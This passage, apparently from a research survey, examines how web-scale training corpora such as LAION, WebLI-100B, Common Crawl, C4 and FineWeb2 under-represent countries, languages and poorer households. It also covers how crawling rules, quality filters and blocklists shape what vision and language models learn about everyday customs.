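A thousand near-identical pictures would teach a model little about a country. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues had CLIP convert each image into a list of numbers, compared every pair of images, and calculated a Vendi score:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of images. The score is roughly the number of distinct images in the set. If a set contains 50 copies of each of two completely different images, two eigenvalues are 0.5, the rest are zero, and the score is 2.

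Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but not always. The rank correlation between the number of images and their variety, averaged over the 20 things, was 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp1B. In Re-LAION, it ranged from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. Mexico has fewer images of roads than Norway (274 compared with 715) but a higher variety score (14.0 compared with 8.8). The Norwegian images mostly show roads through scenery, while the Mexican ones include more people and cars and have captions that mention police and migrants.

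A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the images represent a country better. Images of Mexico's roads score well partly because some show news events, and neither set of images necessarily resembles an ordinary drive to work. The score also depends on how CLIP measures similarity between images, and CLIP recognised objects less accurately in Dollar Street's photos of poorer homes.

### What Stable Diffusion reproduces

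Basu and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on LAION's English images. They generated 250 pictures of each thing for each country, using prompts such as "photo of a house in India", and compared them with real images that had short captions. A moderate to high share of the generated pictures resembled real ones, but almost none of the real images had a close match among the generated pictures. The real images were also 2.7 times as varied on average.

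Some of this gap comes from the prompts, which named only a thing and a country, whereas real captions often contain more detail. A shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' sample had 30,818 American kitchens and only 144 Moroccan ones, yet the generated American kitchens were less varied, with a diversity score of 1.7 against 2.5. Some of the generated "Moroccan kitchens" weren't kitchens, which raised their score. Image counts also would not have predicted the stereotype in the generated cars for India, which looked old and dilapidated although the real images showed a wide range of cars.

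The evidence that patterns in the data carry over into models is better for gender than for countries. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often words such as "sailor" accompanied pictures of men or of women in LAION-400M. These figures predicted 60–70% of the variation in how strongly CLIP and Stable Diffusion linked the same words with men or women. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. Basu and colleagues did not attempt a similar prediction for countries.

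### Captions that name no place

All of these country shares leave out captions that name no place, which made up 55% to 58% of the English captions in the samples that Basu and colleagues took. In Re-LAION, 13% of captions for islands and 20% for flags named no place, compared with 83% for kitchens and 86% for wedding dresses. The shares are therefore least complete for homes and weddings, where customs matter most.

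The captions without a place are unlikely to be a random sample, because reporting bias probably affects place names too. Someone in Ohio who posts a picture of her new kitchen has no reason to call it American, while a tourist who photographs a kitchen in Marrakesh will probably name the city. Kamath and colleagues did not test place names, but their example of a typical caption, "at the game today!", omits the location.

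Estimating countries' shares from captions that name a place could distort them a great deal if captions do so more often in some countries than in others. Suppose country A supplies 60 of every 100 kitchen photographs and country B supplies 40, but captions name the place for 10% of A's and 40% of B's. The count would then include 6 photographs from A and 16 from B, and A's share would appear to be 27% instead of 60%. If Americans, like the people in A, name the place less often than others do, the true American share is higher than the captions suggest. The captions could also overstate the American share, since businesses often name their town for local customers.

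Even a correct place name doesn't identify the photographer. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) used location tags rather than captions to compare Flickr photographs from African countries with those from European countries of similar population. Basu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives rather than local ones.

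Images whose captions name no place probably have the most influence on what a model draws by default, because those captions resemble prompts such as "a photo of a kitchen". A caption that names Morocco mainly teaches the model what to draw when a prompt names Morocco. The low African share is therefore better evidence that the model will respond poorly to prompts about Africa than evidence about its defaults.

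An earlier study, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023), fits this reading. People in 27 countries rated from 1 to 5 how well generated images reflected their surroundings when the prompt named no country. Only the United States (3.35) and India (3.23) scored above 3. Japan scored 1.95, although it is the fifth most-mentioned country in LAION-400M. The comparison with LAION-400M is loose because one of the two generators rated, DALL·E 2, was trained on data that OpenAI has not released.

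Researchers could try to work out the country from the image itself. Basu and colleagues tested two programs built for this, and the better one named the right country for 60% of the images of hills but only 20% of those of kitchens. They recommend that builders of future datasets record where each image comes from.

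## What more images, quality filters and language balance change

To find out how a collection's contents affect a model, someone has to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results, because counting the countries in a finished collection can't show this. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, using WebLI-100B, a collection of 100 billion images from the public web, each paired with text. They varied the number of pairs, whether they applied a quality filter, and the share of pairs from languages with few web pages.

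### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained SigLIP models, which, like CLIP, judge how well a piece of text fits a picture. A SigLIP model converts the image into one list of numbers, x, and the text into another, y, both scaled to length 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their similarity, x · y. The model then calculates

P(match) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − t(x · y)))

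where t and b are two numbers that it learns. Training raises this probability for an image and its own text, and lowers it for an image and some other image's text.

The researchers drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from the full collection and trained models of three sizes (B, L and H, from smallest to largest) on each sample and on the full collection. Every model processed 100 billion pairs, which meant 100 passes through the smaller sample, ten through the larger one and one through the full collection. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computation and differed only in the number of distinct pairs in their training data. The researchers removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language.

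The samples were random, so each country had about the same share of all three. The weights in the formula for how a corpus becomes a default therefore stayed the same, but the larger samples had more examples from rarely pictured places. Telugu, an Indian language with 0.036% of the pages, would have roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest sample and 36 million in the full collection.

One of the study's two kinds of test is zero-shot classification. The model gets a photograph and a list of names, such as "stove" and "sofa", and picks the name it scores as most similar to the image. "Zero-shot" means that the model sees no labelled examples first.

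In 10-shot geolocalisation, the researchers leave the model unchanged and use up to ten photographs from each country to fit a simple formula that predicts the country from the numbers the model produces for each image. They then check how often the formula predicts the right country for new photographs. Random guessing among Dollar Street's 63 countries would be right less than 2% of the time.

### Ten times as many images

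Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs reduced the H model's ImageNet error only from 25.6% to 24.9%, but it raised the L model's accuracy at identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken from 35.9% to 41.7%. The two models differ in size, but the contrast holds within each size. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 10 billion and then 100 billion pairs.

| Model | ImageNet objects | Dollar Street objects | Dollar Street countries |
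|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60.6 → 61.0 | 48.1 → 48.4 | 24.2 → 27.9 |
| L | 70.3 → 71.5 | 51.9 → 51.0 | 35.9 → 41.7 |
| H | 74.4 → 75.1 | 51.4 → 52.6 | 40.9 → 46.3 |

The researchers count both Dollar Street tests as measures of cultural diversity, and across all such tests the gains were unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). On standard tests such as ImageNet, they found no significant difference (p = 0.9). On Dollar Street, the extra data made the models much better at telling where a photograph came from but hardly any better at naming the object in it. The results are somewhat noisy, as the L model identified where photographs came from no better with 10 billion pairs than with 1 billion (36.4%).

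More data also improved results for some rare languages. In a test with captions in 36 languages, the H model found the right Telugu caption for an image 34.7% of the time when trained on the full collection, up from 26.9% with 10 billion pairs. Its accuracy for Maori, which has only 0.001% of the pages, stayed at about 1%.

### The gap between rich and poor homes

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* also claims that 100 billion pairs reduce the differences in accuracy between groups. The paper's figures for household income mostly don't support this. The next table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between Dollar Street homes with more than $1,998 a month and those with up to $200.

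| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| L | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| H | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed for the smallest model, widened slightly for the middle one and was unchanged overall for the largest. Between 10 and 100 billion pairs, the H model's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.1% in the poorest homes and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% in the richest. The two income groups in between gained 1.9 and 3.6 points.

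The claim is better supported for regions. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst region narrowed for all three model sizes when the data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, for example from 4.0 to 2.8 points for the L model. GeoDE's contributors are probably much better off than the poorest Dollar Street families, so the two results are compatible. Dollar Street's labels may also limit how much more data can help, since more web pages are unlikely to teach a model to call a cooling pot a refrigerator.

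### What a quality filter removes

Many web captions are useless for training because they are just search keywords or the word "image". Developers therefore often use CLIP-score filtering, in which they use CLIP itself to calculate the similarity between each image and its caption, then discard every pair below a chosen threshold. The builders of LAION and DataComp1B both did this, so the country shares that Basu and colleagues found in those collections describe only the pairs that passed the filter.

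In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined what the filter discards by applying it to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw pool and keeping the top 30%. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other language, as one would expect from a filter that learned from English captions. Spanish, Dutch and French were among the languages with the next-highest pass rates. English made up 35.5% of a sample of the raw pool, so a pass rate of 48%, compared with 30% overall, implies a share of about 57% after filtering.

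Most of the national web domains with the lowest pass rates also belonged to non-Western countries. In English text alone, the differences between Western and non-Western sources were smaller but sometimes remained. Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups already rare in the raw pool lose a larger proportion of their data.

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. This may affect which customs models learn. A stock picture of a family dinner usually shows actors at a carefully laid table, with a caption that describes them exactly, while an ordinary family's snapshot is likely to have a vaguer caption.

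These pass rates don't prove that the filter undervalues a region's images, because captions on websites in some countries may be worse. Hong and colleagues also didn't train any models on the filtered data. The WebLI-100B researchers trained models on three sets of 5 billion pairs. They used CLIP to select the first set, which had only English captions. They selected the second with a classifier they had trained on raw web data to detect mismatched captions. The third was an unfiltered sample of English pairs. The table shows the L model's accuracy in per cent after it had processed 30 billion pairs.

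| Test | Unfiltered | CLIP filter | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Dollar Street objects | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Dollar Street countries | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| GeoDE countries | 31.2 | 21.8 | 13.2 |

CLIP filtering raised the ImageNet score by less than half a point and lowered the score for identifying where photographs were taken by about ten points. The CLIP-filtered set and the unfiltered sample were both in English, so a loss of other languages can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that filters can harm cultural diversity, but the classifier had mixed results, producing the worst model for places and landmarks and the best one for household objects.

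One possible explanation is that both filters favour captions that describe what is visible. "White gas stove with four burners" would score well, but "Our kitchen in Marrakesh" might not, because nothing in the picture shows that the kitchen is in Marrakesh. Yet the second caption is the one that could teach a model what Moroccan kitchens look like. The researchers did not test this explanation.

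### English pages and the rest of the web

Many developers have used an even simpler filter and kept only English captions. *No Filter*, an earlier Google DeepMind study (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024), measured the drawbacks of this approach. The researchers trained B-sized SigLIP models on English image-caption pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with the text machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained three models per version to check that differences weren't due to chance. Because the translated version's text is all in English, any advantage it has over the English-only version must come from the additional images and what their captions say.

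The model trained with translated captions recognised 49.5% of landmarks, compared with 43.8% for the English-only model, which labelled Iran's Milad Tower as Canada's CN Tower. With ten examples per country, the translated-caption model identified the country correctly for 26.2% of GeoDE photographs, compared with 16.4% for the English-only model. It was slightly better at Dollar Street objects (50.0% against 48.5%) but worse on ImageNet (68.2% against 70.4%), so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would have chosen the English-only data.

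The income gap on Dollar Street was 32.5 points for the English-only model and 27.4 for the translated one. That 5.1-point drop is larger than any change from increasing the data from 10 to 100 billion pairs. The comparison is loose because the two studies trained their models differently, but it suggests that changing whose pages a collection includes improves results for poor homes more than adding more of the same mixture.

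Pouget and colleagues also trained a model on translated global data for the first five sixths of its training and on English data for the last sixth. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet but recognised 45.9% of landmarks, so the final sixth had undone nearly two thirds of the gain from global data. The data used last evidently has a large effect, even when both stages use the same training method.

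Filtering and language also interact. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compared models trained on the top 30% of captions, with and without translating the captions into English before filtering. Translation raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2% on average and by 5.5% for African images, the largest gain of any region. This fits the finding that CLIP filtering rejects more captions in other languages. Translating a good Swahili caption first gives it a better chance of passing the filter.

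### Raising seven languages to 1%

English accounts for 35.4% of the pages in WebLI-100B, while Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together account for 0.8%. Hindi has slightly fewer pages than Croatian, even though it has hundreds of millions of speakers.

In the language experiment, the WebLI-100B researchers upsampled these seven languages, showing the model their image-caption pairs more often until each language made up 1% of training. For the L model trained on the full collection, average accuracy at matching images and captions rose from 25.0% to 29.9% in the seven languages and fell by only 0.3 points in the others.

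The gains were uneven. The model found the right Swahili caption for 34.2% of images, up from 20.5%, but Hindi did not improve. Upsampling only repeats existing material. If Maori's share of the pairs matches its share of the pages, the full collection has about 1 million Maori pairs, and the model would have seen each of them about 1,000 times. Even so, its accuracy at finding the right image for a Maori caption rose only from 0.4% to 3.8%.

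The researchers say that upsampling also improved cultural diversity, but the evidence for this is weak. Average accuracy on the cultural tests rose by 0.7 points with the full collection and fell slightly with the two smaller samples. Even with the full collection, the model's accuracy at identifying where photographs were taken rose from 42.2% to 46.7% on GeoDE but fell from 41.7% to 40.6% on Dollar Street.

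### Models since 2025

Nobody outside Google can repeat the 100-billion-pair experiment exactly, because the company has not released the data. But two newer model families offer some evidence on mixing languages.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, followed the advice in *No Filter* and took 10% of their training pairs from non-English pages. Compared with the original SigLIP, an L-sized model improved from 36.2% to 44.4% at identifying the region of GeoDE photographs and from 52.1% to 55.2% at recognizing Dollar Street objects. But when they broke the results down by income and region, they found very minor benefits or none. They also changed the training method, so the improvements may not be entirely due to the data.

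*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used captions from the worldwide web in their original languages. Its L-sized model did worse on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart, as in *No Filter*, but the larger H-sized model did better (81.3% against 80.5%). The global models also processed more pairs, in proportion to the added data, so they used more compute than the English-only models. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a large enough budget can include the rest of the world without giving up English performance.

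### Placing a photograph and knowing its customs

The clearest gains in these experiments are in geolocalisation, which doesn't require knowing a country's norms. A model can identify a country from plants, electrical sockets or the writing on a packet without learning how people there behave. Its numerical representations of photographs from the same country only have to share some features. It need not connect the word "Kenya" with Kenyan photographs, because the ten labelled examples supply the country's name. None of the tests measured which customs a model assumes when the prompt names no country, such as how people greet a guest. More captions from more countries may not teach a model such customs if speakers of every language leave out the obvious, as Kamath and colleagues concluded from their test of translated captions.

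The WebLI-100B researchers also connected their L-sized image models to a language model so that the combined system could write captions and answer questions. Across several dozen tasks, they found no consistent benefit from the larger collection. The task most related to culture was MaRVL, in which a model judges whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. Speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose its subjects and pictures. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy from 76.2% to 76.6% in one version of the system and from 76.8% to 77.0% in the other.

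## Whose web pages Common Crawl and C4 collect and keep

Chat models probably learn more about customs from text than from pictures, and much of that text comes from Common Crawl. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, notes that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the data for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. Because OpenAI repeated smaller sources such as Wikipedia more often during training, Common Crawl made up about 60% of the text used in training, counting repeats, according to OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

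A web page reaches a model through Common Crawl only if the crawler fetches it and the developer's filters then keep it.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. Its October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages, a small part of the web. Each monthly crawl is a sample from the crawler's list of known addresses, which already had 25 billion entries in August 2023.

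Since 2017 the choice has depended mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a website by following links from other websites:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

Suppose that 10,000 sites link to an online encyclopedia and that nobody links to any of those sites. The encyclopedia scores 10,000. A local history society whose only link comes from the encyclopedia scores 5,001, because the encyclopedia adds 1 and each of the 10,000 sites adds ½. A town's community site whose only links come from ten local shops that nobody links to scores 10, even if it has far more readers than the history society.

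The crawler is more likely to visit high-scoring sites and takes more pages from them, though it also prioritises addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while. Common Crawl's staff told Baack that this scoring method keeps out spam better than the alternatives. But it favours sites that are only a few links away from well-connected sites, many of which are probably in rich countries. Baack argues that the method makes pages from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. His evidence comes from interviews and documents, so he can't say how many pages from any country are left out.

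Other sites are missing because they block the crawler. Facebook has long done so, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now block it to keep their articles out of AI training. Facebook's absence may matter especially for everyday norms, since in many countries people discuss weddings, meals and neighbours there more than on public websites.

Common Crawl also runs its crawler from the United States, and websites with several language versions tend to send it the English one. According to Common Crawl's release notes, its engineers at one point set the crawler to ask for English explicitly. A hotel in Izmir with Turkish and English pages might then contribute only the English page, which it wrote for foreign guests.

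Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned toward English and has tried to correct this. Some crawls start partly from 2 or 3 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. In 2025 Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 volunteers had contributed over 4,700 more non-English addresses. That is a tiny number compared with 2 billion pages, but each address can lead the crawler to others.

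Common Crawl's archive isn't a statistically representative sample of the web, though its director described it to Baack as an "academic sampling of the web". Drawing a representative sample would require a list of the whole web, and the staff say they don't know how big the web is.

Common Crawl's statistics suggest how much the choice of pages can matter. The table gives the percentage of pages by web address ending, grouping national endings such as .de and .ng by continent. The last column covers the crawls up to March 2026.

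| Ending | 2012 | 2015 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 61.3 | 76.5 | 60.8 | 45.0 |
| Europe | 22.8 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 |
| Asia | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| South America | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Africa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The share of Common Crawl's pages with European domain endings fell from 22.8% to 4.7% in 2015 and was back above 21% within five years. For some years Common Crawl had relied mostly on lists of addresses donated by companies such as the search engine blekko, and by 2017 it had moved to link-based ranking. The timing suggests that the swing came from these changes in how it found pages rather than from changes in Europe's web. Developers who train on old crawls therefore also inherit the geographic mix of those crawls. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-3's data from crawls made between 2016 and 2019.

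The share of pages with African domain endings has doubled since 2017 but is still only 0.6%. These figures can't show any country's true share, because more than half of the pages have domain endings that aren't assigned to any continent. Those pages include most American sites, so North America's measured share is just 1.6%, which is clearly too low.

### Page counts and speakers

A page's language is easier to measure than its country. In the July 2026 crawl, 40.6% of pages were mainly in English, 1.3% in Turkish, 0.7% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic, according to figures collected in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026).

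Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, compare the language shares in the March 2026 crawl with estimates of how many people speak each language, including as a second language. The last column below is a rough calculation from their figures and the size of that crawl, 1.97 billion pages.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
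| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 540 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 870 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 90 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 160 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 2,300 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 110 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 35 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 11 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,000 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 2.5 |

Tamil has the same share of pages as Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers. English has by far the most pages, but Czech and Icelandic each have about four times as many per speaker. The per-speaker figure for English would vary by country if its 1.5 billion speakers could be split that way, since they include many people in India, Nigeria and the Philippines who may have written few of the pages.

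A language's share of the data can also be misleading when its speakers write in a second language. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is largely in English, so Tagalog's tiny share is a poor guide to how much Filipinos write.

Models tend to translate a language better when it makes up more of Common Crawl. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. The gap between common and rare languages is narrowing with newer models. But a model that translates a language well may not know its speakers' everyday norms, such as what a guest should bring to a Tamil wedding.

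It is unclear how much of the English in Common Crawl reflects the web and how much comes from the way the crawler works, because estimates of English's share of the web differ. The survey company W3Techs put English at 49.6% of websites in July 2026, while *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory that studies languages on the internet, puts it at about 20% of all web pages. Much of the difference probably comes from multilingual sites. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual and offer five languages on average, so 100 websites have about 160 language versions. A survey that records one version per site misses 60 of those, and the one it records will often be English. If OBDILCI is right, English's share of Common Crawl is about twice its share of the web. But OBDILCI's figure is partly computed from other estimates, so it is weaker evidence than a direct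 count.

The language labels contain errors too. Common Crawl uses a program called CLD2, which can identify 160 languages, and counts each page under the first language the program returns. CLD2 cannot correctly label pages in the world's thousands of other languages. Burkert and colleagues think it also undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

The number of English pages creates a further problem for the rarest languages. Fijian's share of the March 2026 crawl was 0.0001%, or about 2,000 pages, while English had about 800 million. If CLD2 mistook just one English page in a million for Fijian, 800 of the 2,000 "Fijian" pages, or 40%, would be in English. In February 2026 Common Crawl released *CommonLID*, a test of language identification on web text in 109 languages, which should make such errors easier to find.

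### Where C4's pages come from

Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the English pages in Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. C4 has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, and Google trained its T5 models on it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is one of the first detailed audits of a corpus this size.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" (Dodge et al., 2021) drew 175,000 web addresses at random from C4 and looked up the country of each server. The United States had 51.3% of them, or about 90,000 pages. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States, but India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States (roughly 3,000), the Philippines 0.1% (roughly 90), Pakistan 0.06% (roughly 50) and Nigeria 0.03% (roughly 30).

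Server location almost certainly makes the imbalance look worse than it is, since sites in poorer countries often rent servers in richer ones. Some internet companies also keep copies of a site in several places and send each visitor to the nearest, so the apparent location can depend on where the researcher is. Both errors would tend to undercount Nigerian pages, and few foreign companies are likely to have hosted their websites in Lagos to offset this. So Nigerians probably wrote more than 30 of the 175,000 pages, but server locations can't show whether the true number is 60 or 1,500.

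National web endings are only a partial check on the server data, because many addresses end in .com, which isn't tied to a country. Dodge and colleagues noticed that some endings belonging to English-speaking countries other than the United States supplied relatively little text, while Russia's .ru was among the top 25 even though C4 is meant to be in English. This pattern fits the server data.

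The audit also shows that many of C4's pages have little to do with daily life. Google's patent archive supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's, and Google had machine-translated many of these. So C4 contains a good deal of English text from Japan that describes inventions rather than daily life. Wikipedia, scientific journals and large newspapers were also among the largest sources.

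Even within the news, the choice of outlet can change what a model learns about a group of people. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Of the words that carried sentiment, 73.2% were positive in the "Jewish" paragraphs and 65.7% in the "Arab" ones. The difference was 4.5 percentage points in C4's New York Times articles and zero in its articles from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. A question-answering model built on T5 had a similar bias. When a question offered two ethnicities and asked, for example, which woman was the bad driver, the model tended to link "Jewish" with flattering descriptions and "Arab" with unflattering ones. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused this bias. Showing that would require retraining the model on a different selection of outlets.

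Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of audit to ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?* and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a large text corpus, and about half of LAION's English image captions were duplicates. Duplicates give a text more weight in setting the model's defaults. If one person writes an American article on table manners, hundreds of websites copy it, and the developer doesn't remove the copies, the model trains on that article hundreds of times.

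### What C4's cleaning rules removed

The English pages in the April 2019 archive came to 1.4 trillion tokens, and Google's rules removed almost nine tenths of that. They dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and then every page with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and any page that contained a word from a public blocklist of "bad" words.

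The first rules are meant to keep prose and discard menus and error messages. They would also remove a shop's opening hours and a recipe's ingredients, because people seldom put full stops after either. A model can still learn when shops close from sentences such as "everything shuts for lunch at two", but that is the kind of sentence a visitor writes, and reporting bias already favours visitors' accounts.

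The blocklist is the only rule whose effects Dodge and colleagues measured in detail. It was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It removed about 30 million documents, or 8% of those that had survived the other rules, but these contained 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This is expected because the rule drops a whole page for a single listed word, and a long page has more chances to contain one.

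Most pages the blocklist removed were not pornographic. The researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held only 31% of them. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages mentioning sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages mentioning ethnic groups. In a hand-checked sample, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The blocklist therefore removed some ordinary descriptions of gay couples' lives, which could affect what a model trained on C4 learns about families.

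Dodge and colleagues also used software to estimate which variety of American English each document resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in what the software calls Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A blocklist removes documents that contain certain words, and social groups differ in which words they consider rude. Some words on this list are slurs when outsiders use them but friendly when used within the group.

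The blocklist explains only part of why C4 has so little African American English. The variety makes up 0.07% of the final corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Either most of the shortage arose earlier, or the software missed many of the documents. It learned the four varieties from tweets, and an African American lawyer's website may well use the same formal English as any other lawyer's.

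### Filters that learn from chosen examples

Instead of banning words, many developers train a classifier to recognise good pages. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. Its classifier learned to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from text that OpenAI considered good, namely Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's rule for keeping pages, which included some randomness, works out as

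P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page that scored 1 was certain to stay. The probability was 42% at a score of 0.9, 19% at 0.8, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at zero. Small differences in score near the top therefore changed a page's chances a lot. If one town's pages scored 0.9 and another's 0.8, the first town's pages would be kept at more than twice the rate of the second's.

This filter favours pages that resemble what Wikipedia editors, published authors and Reddit users write or like. Baack criticises Reddit upvotes as a measure of quality because the site's users are a fairly uniform group. The same objection applies to Pile-CC, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl. The research group EleutherAI made it with a classifier that used pages with at least three Reddit upvotes as examples of good text.

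Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested which writing such a filter scores highly in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score articles from high-school newspapers across the United States. School newspapers suited the test because the students who write them are close in age, write for a similar purpose, and have a known location that researchers can match with census data.

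The classifier was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, or from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match more defensible measures of quality, namely how factually reliable news sources were and which books had won literary prizes.

The classifier does not use income as an input. The link is probably that students at well-funded schools have more help in producing articles that read like professional journalism, and perhaps more reason to write about national politics than about the school canteen. As with the Dollar Street photographs from India, the difference appears within one country, so it can't be due to language or nationality. However, the study covers only American teenagers, and the researchers did not train a model to see whether removing the low-scoring articles changed its behaviour.

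*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers many more kinds of author. The researchers collected "about" pages, where people and organisations introduce themselves, from 10.3 million websites. They extracted the interests, occupations or other social roles, and places mentioned on these pages, then applied ten quality and English-language filters to see whose pages each would remove.

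Some quality classifiers behave like topic filters. This affects occupations unequally, because people's websites are mostly about their work. A classifier trained on encyclopedia articles and news as examples of good text will tend to favour a political scientist's pages over those of a wedding caterer who knows what families in her town serve their guests, however well the caterer writes.

The English filters removed some English pages from certain parts of the world. These filters select text that resembles the English in their training data. Pages with unfamiliar names, local words or a few sentences in another language are more likely to score below a strict threshold like C4's 99%, so a filter can drop an Indian or Nigerian author's English page. *AboutMe* covers only authors who chose to describe themselves.

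Newer filters use different examples. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project, trained its classifier on answers to instructions and on posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. For its English corpus FineWeb-Edu, the AI company Hugging Face had a language model grade pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the grades. Both choices make sense for a model meant to explain things well, but people learn most everyday norms at home. A page about a cousin's engagement party, for example, has little educational value by this standard.

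These classifiers also disagree about languages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared their scores for English and non-English websites. DCLM's median score was 0.001 for English sites and 0.289 for the others. A classifier called Nemotron Quality scored English sites higher (0.487 and 0.369), and FineWeb-Edu's scores hardly differed (0.203 and 0.211). DCLM's gap probably arises because its classifier learned from English text and gives unreliable scores to anything else. This does little harm in an English-only corpus, where the language filter has already removed those other pages, but a developer who applied the same classifier to the whole web would get a very odd mixture of pages.

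### Corpora from 2025 and 2026

For most of these years, developers who wanted text in other languages applied rules designed for English. Hugging Face's *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 100 Common Crawl archives and covers more than 1,000 languages. It sets its filters separately for each language because the same rule can affect languages differently. A minimum word count, for example, is stricter for a language that packs a whole phrase into one word. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which covers 2,282 languages, criticises this language-by-language approach as slow and expensive. It instead filters by looking for documents that are statistically unusual.

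Careful filtering can't add authors who aren't on the web, and in some languages a large part of the remaining text comes from state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) calculated state media's share of FineWeb2 by language. It was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen, 7.8% for Belarusian and 6.8% for Khmer, mostly from outlets that the state controls. The share was only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. Adding more Uyghur text from the same sources would improve a model's grammar but might make its picture of Uyghur family life and religion less accurate.

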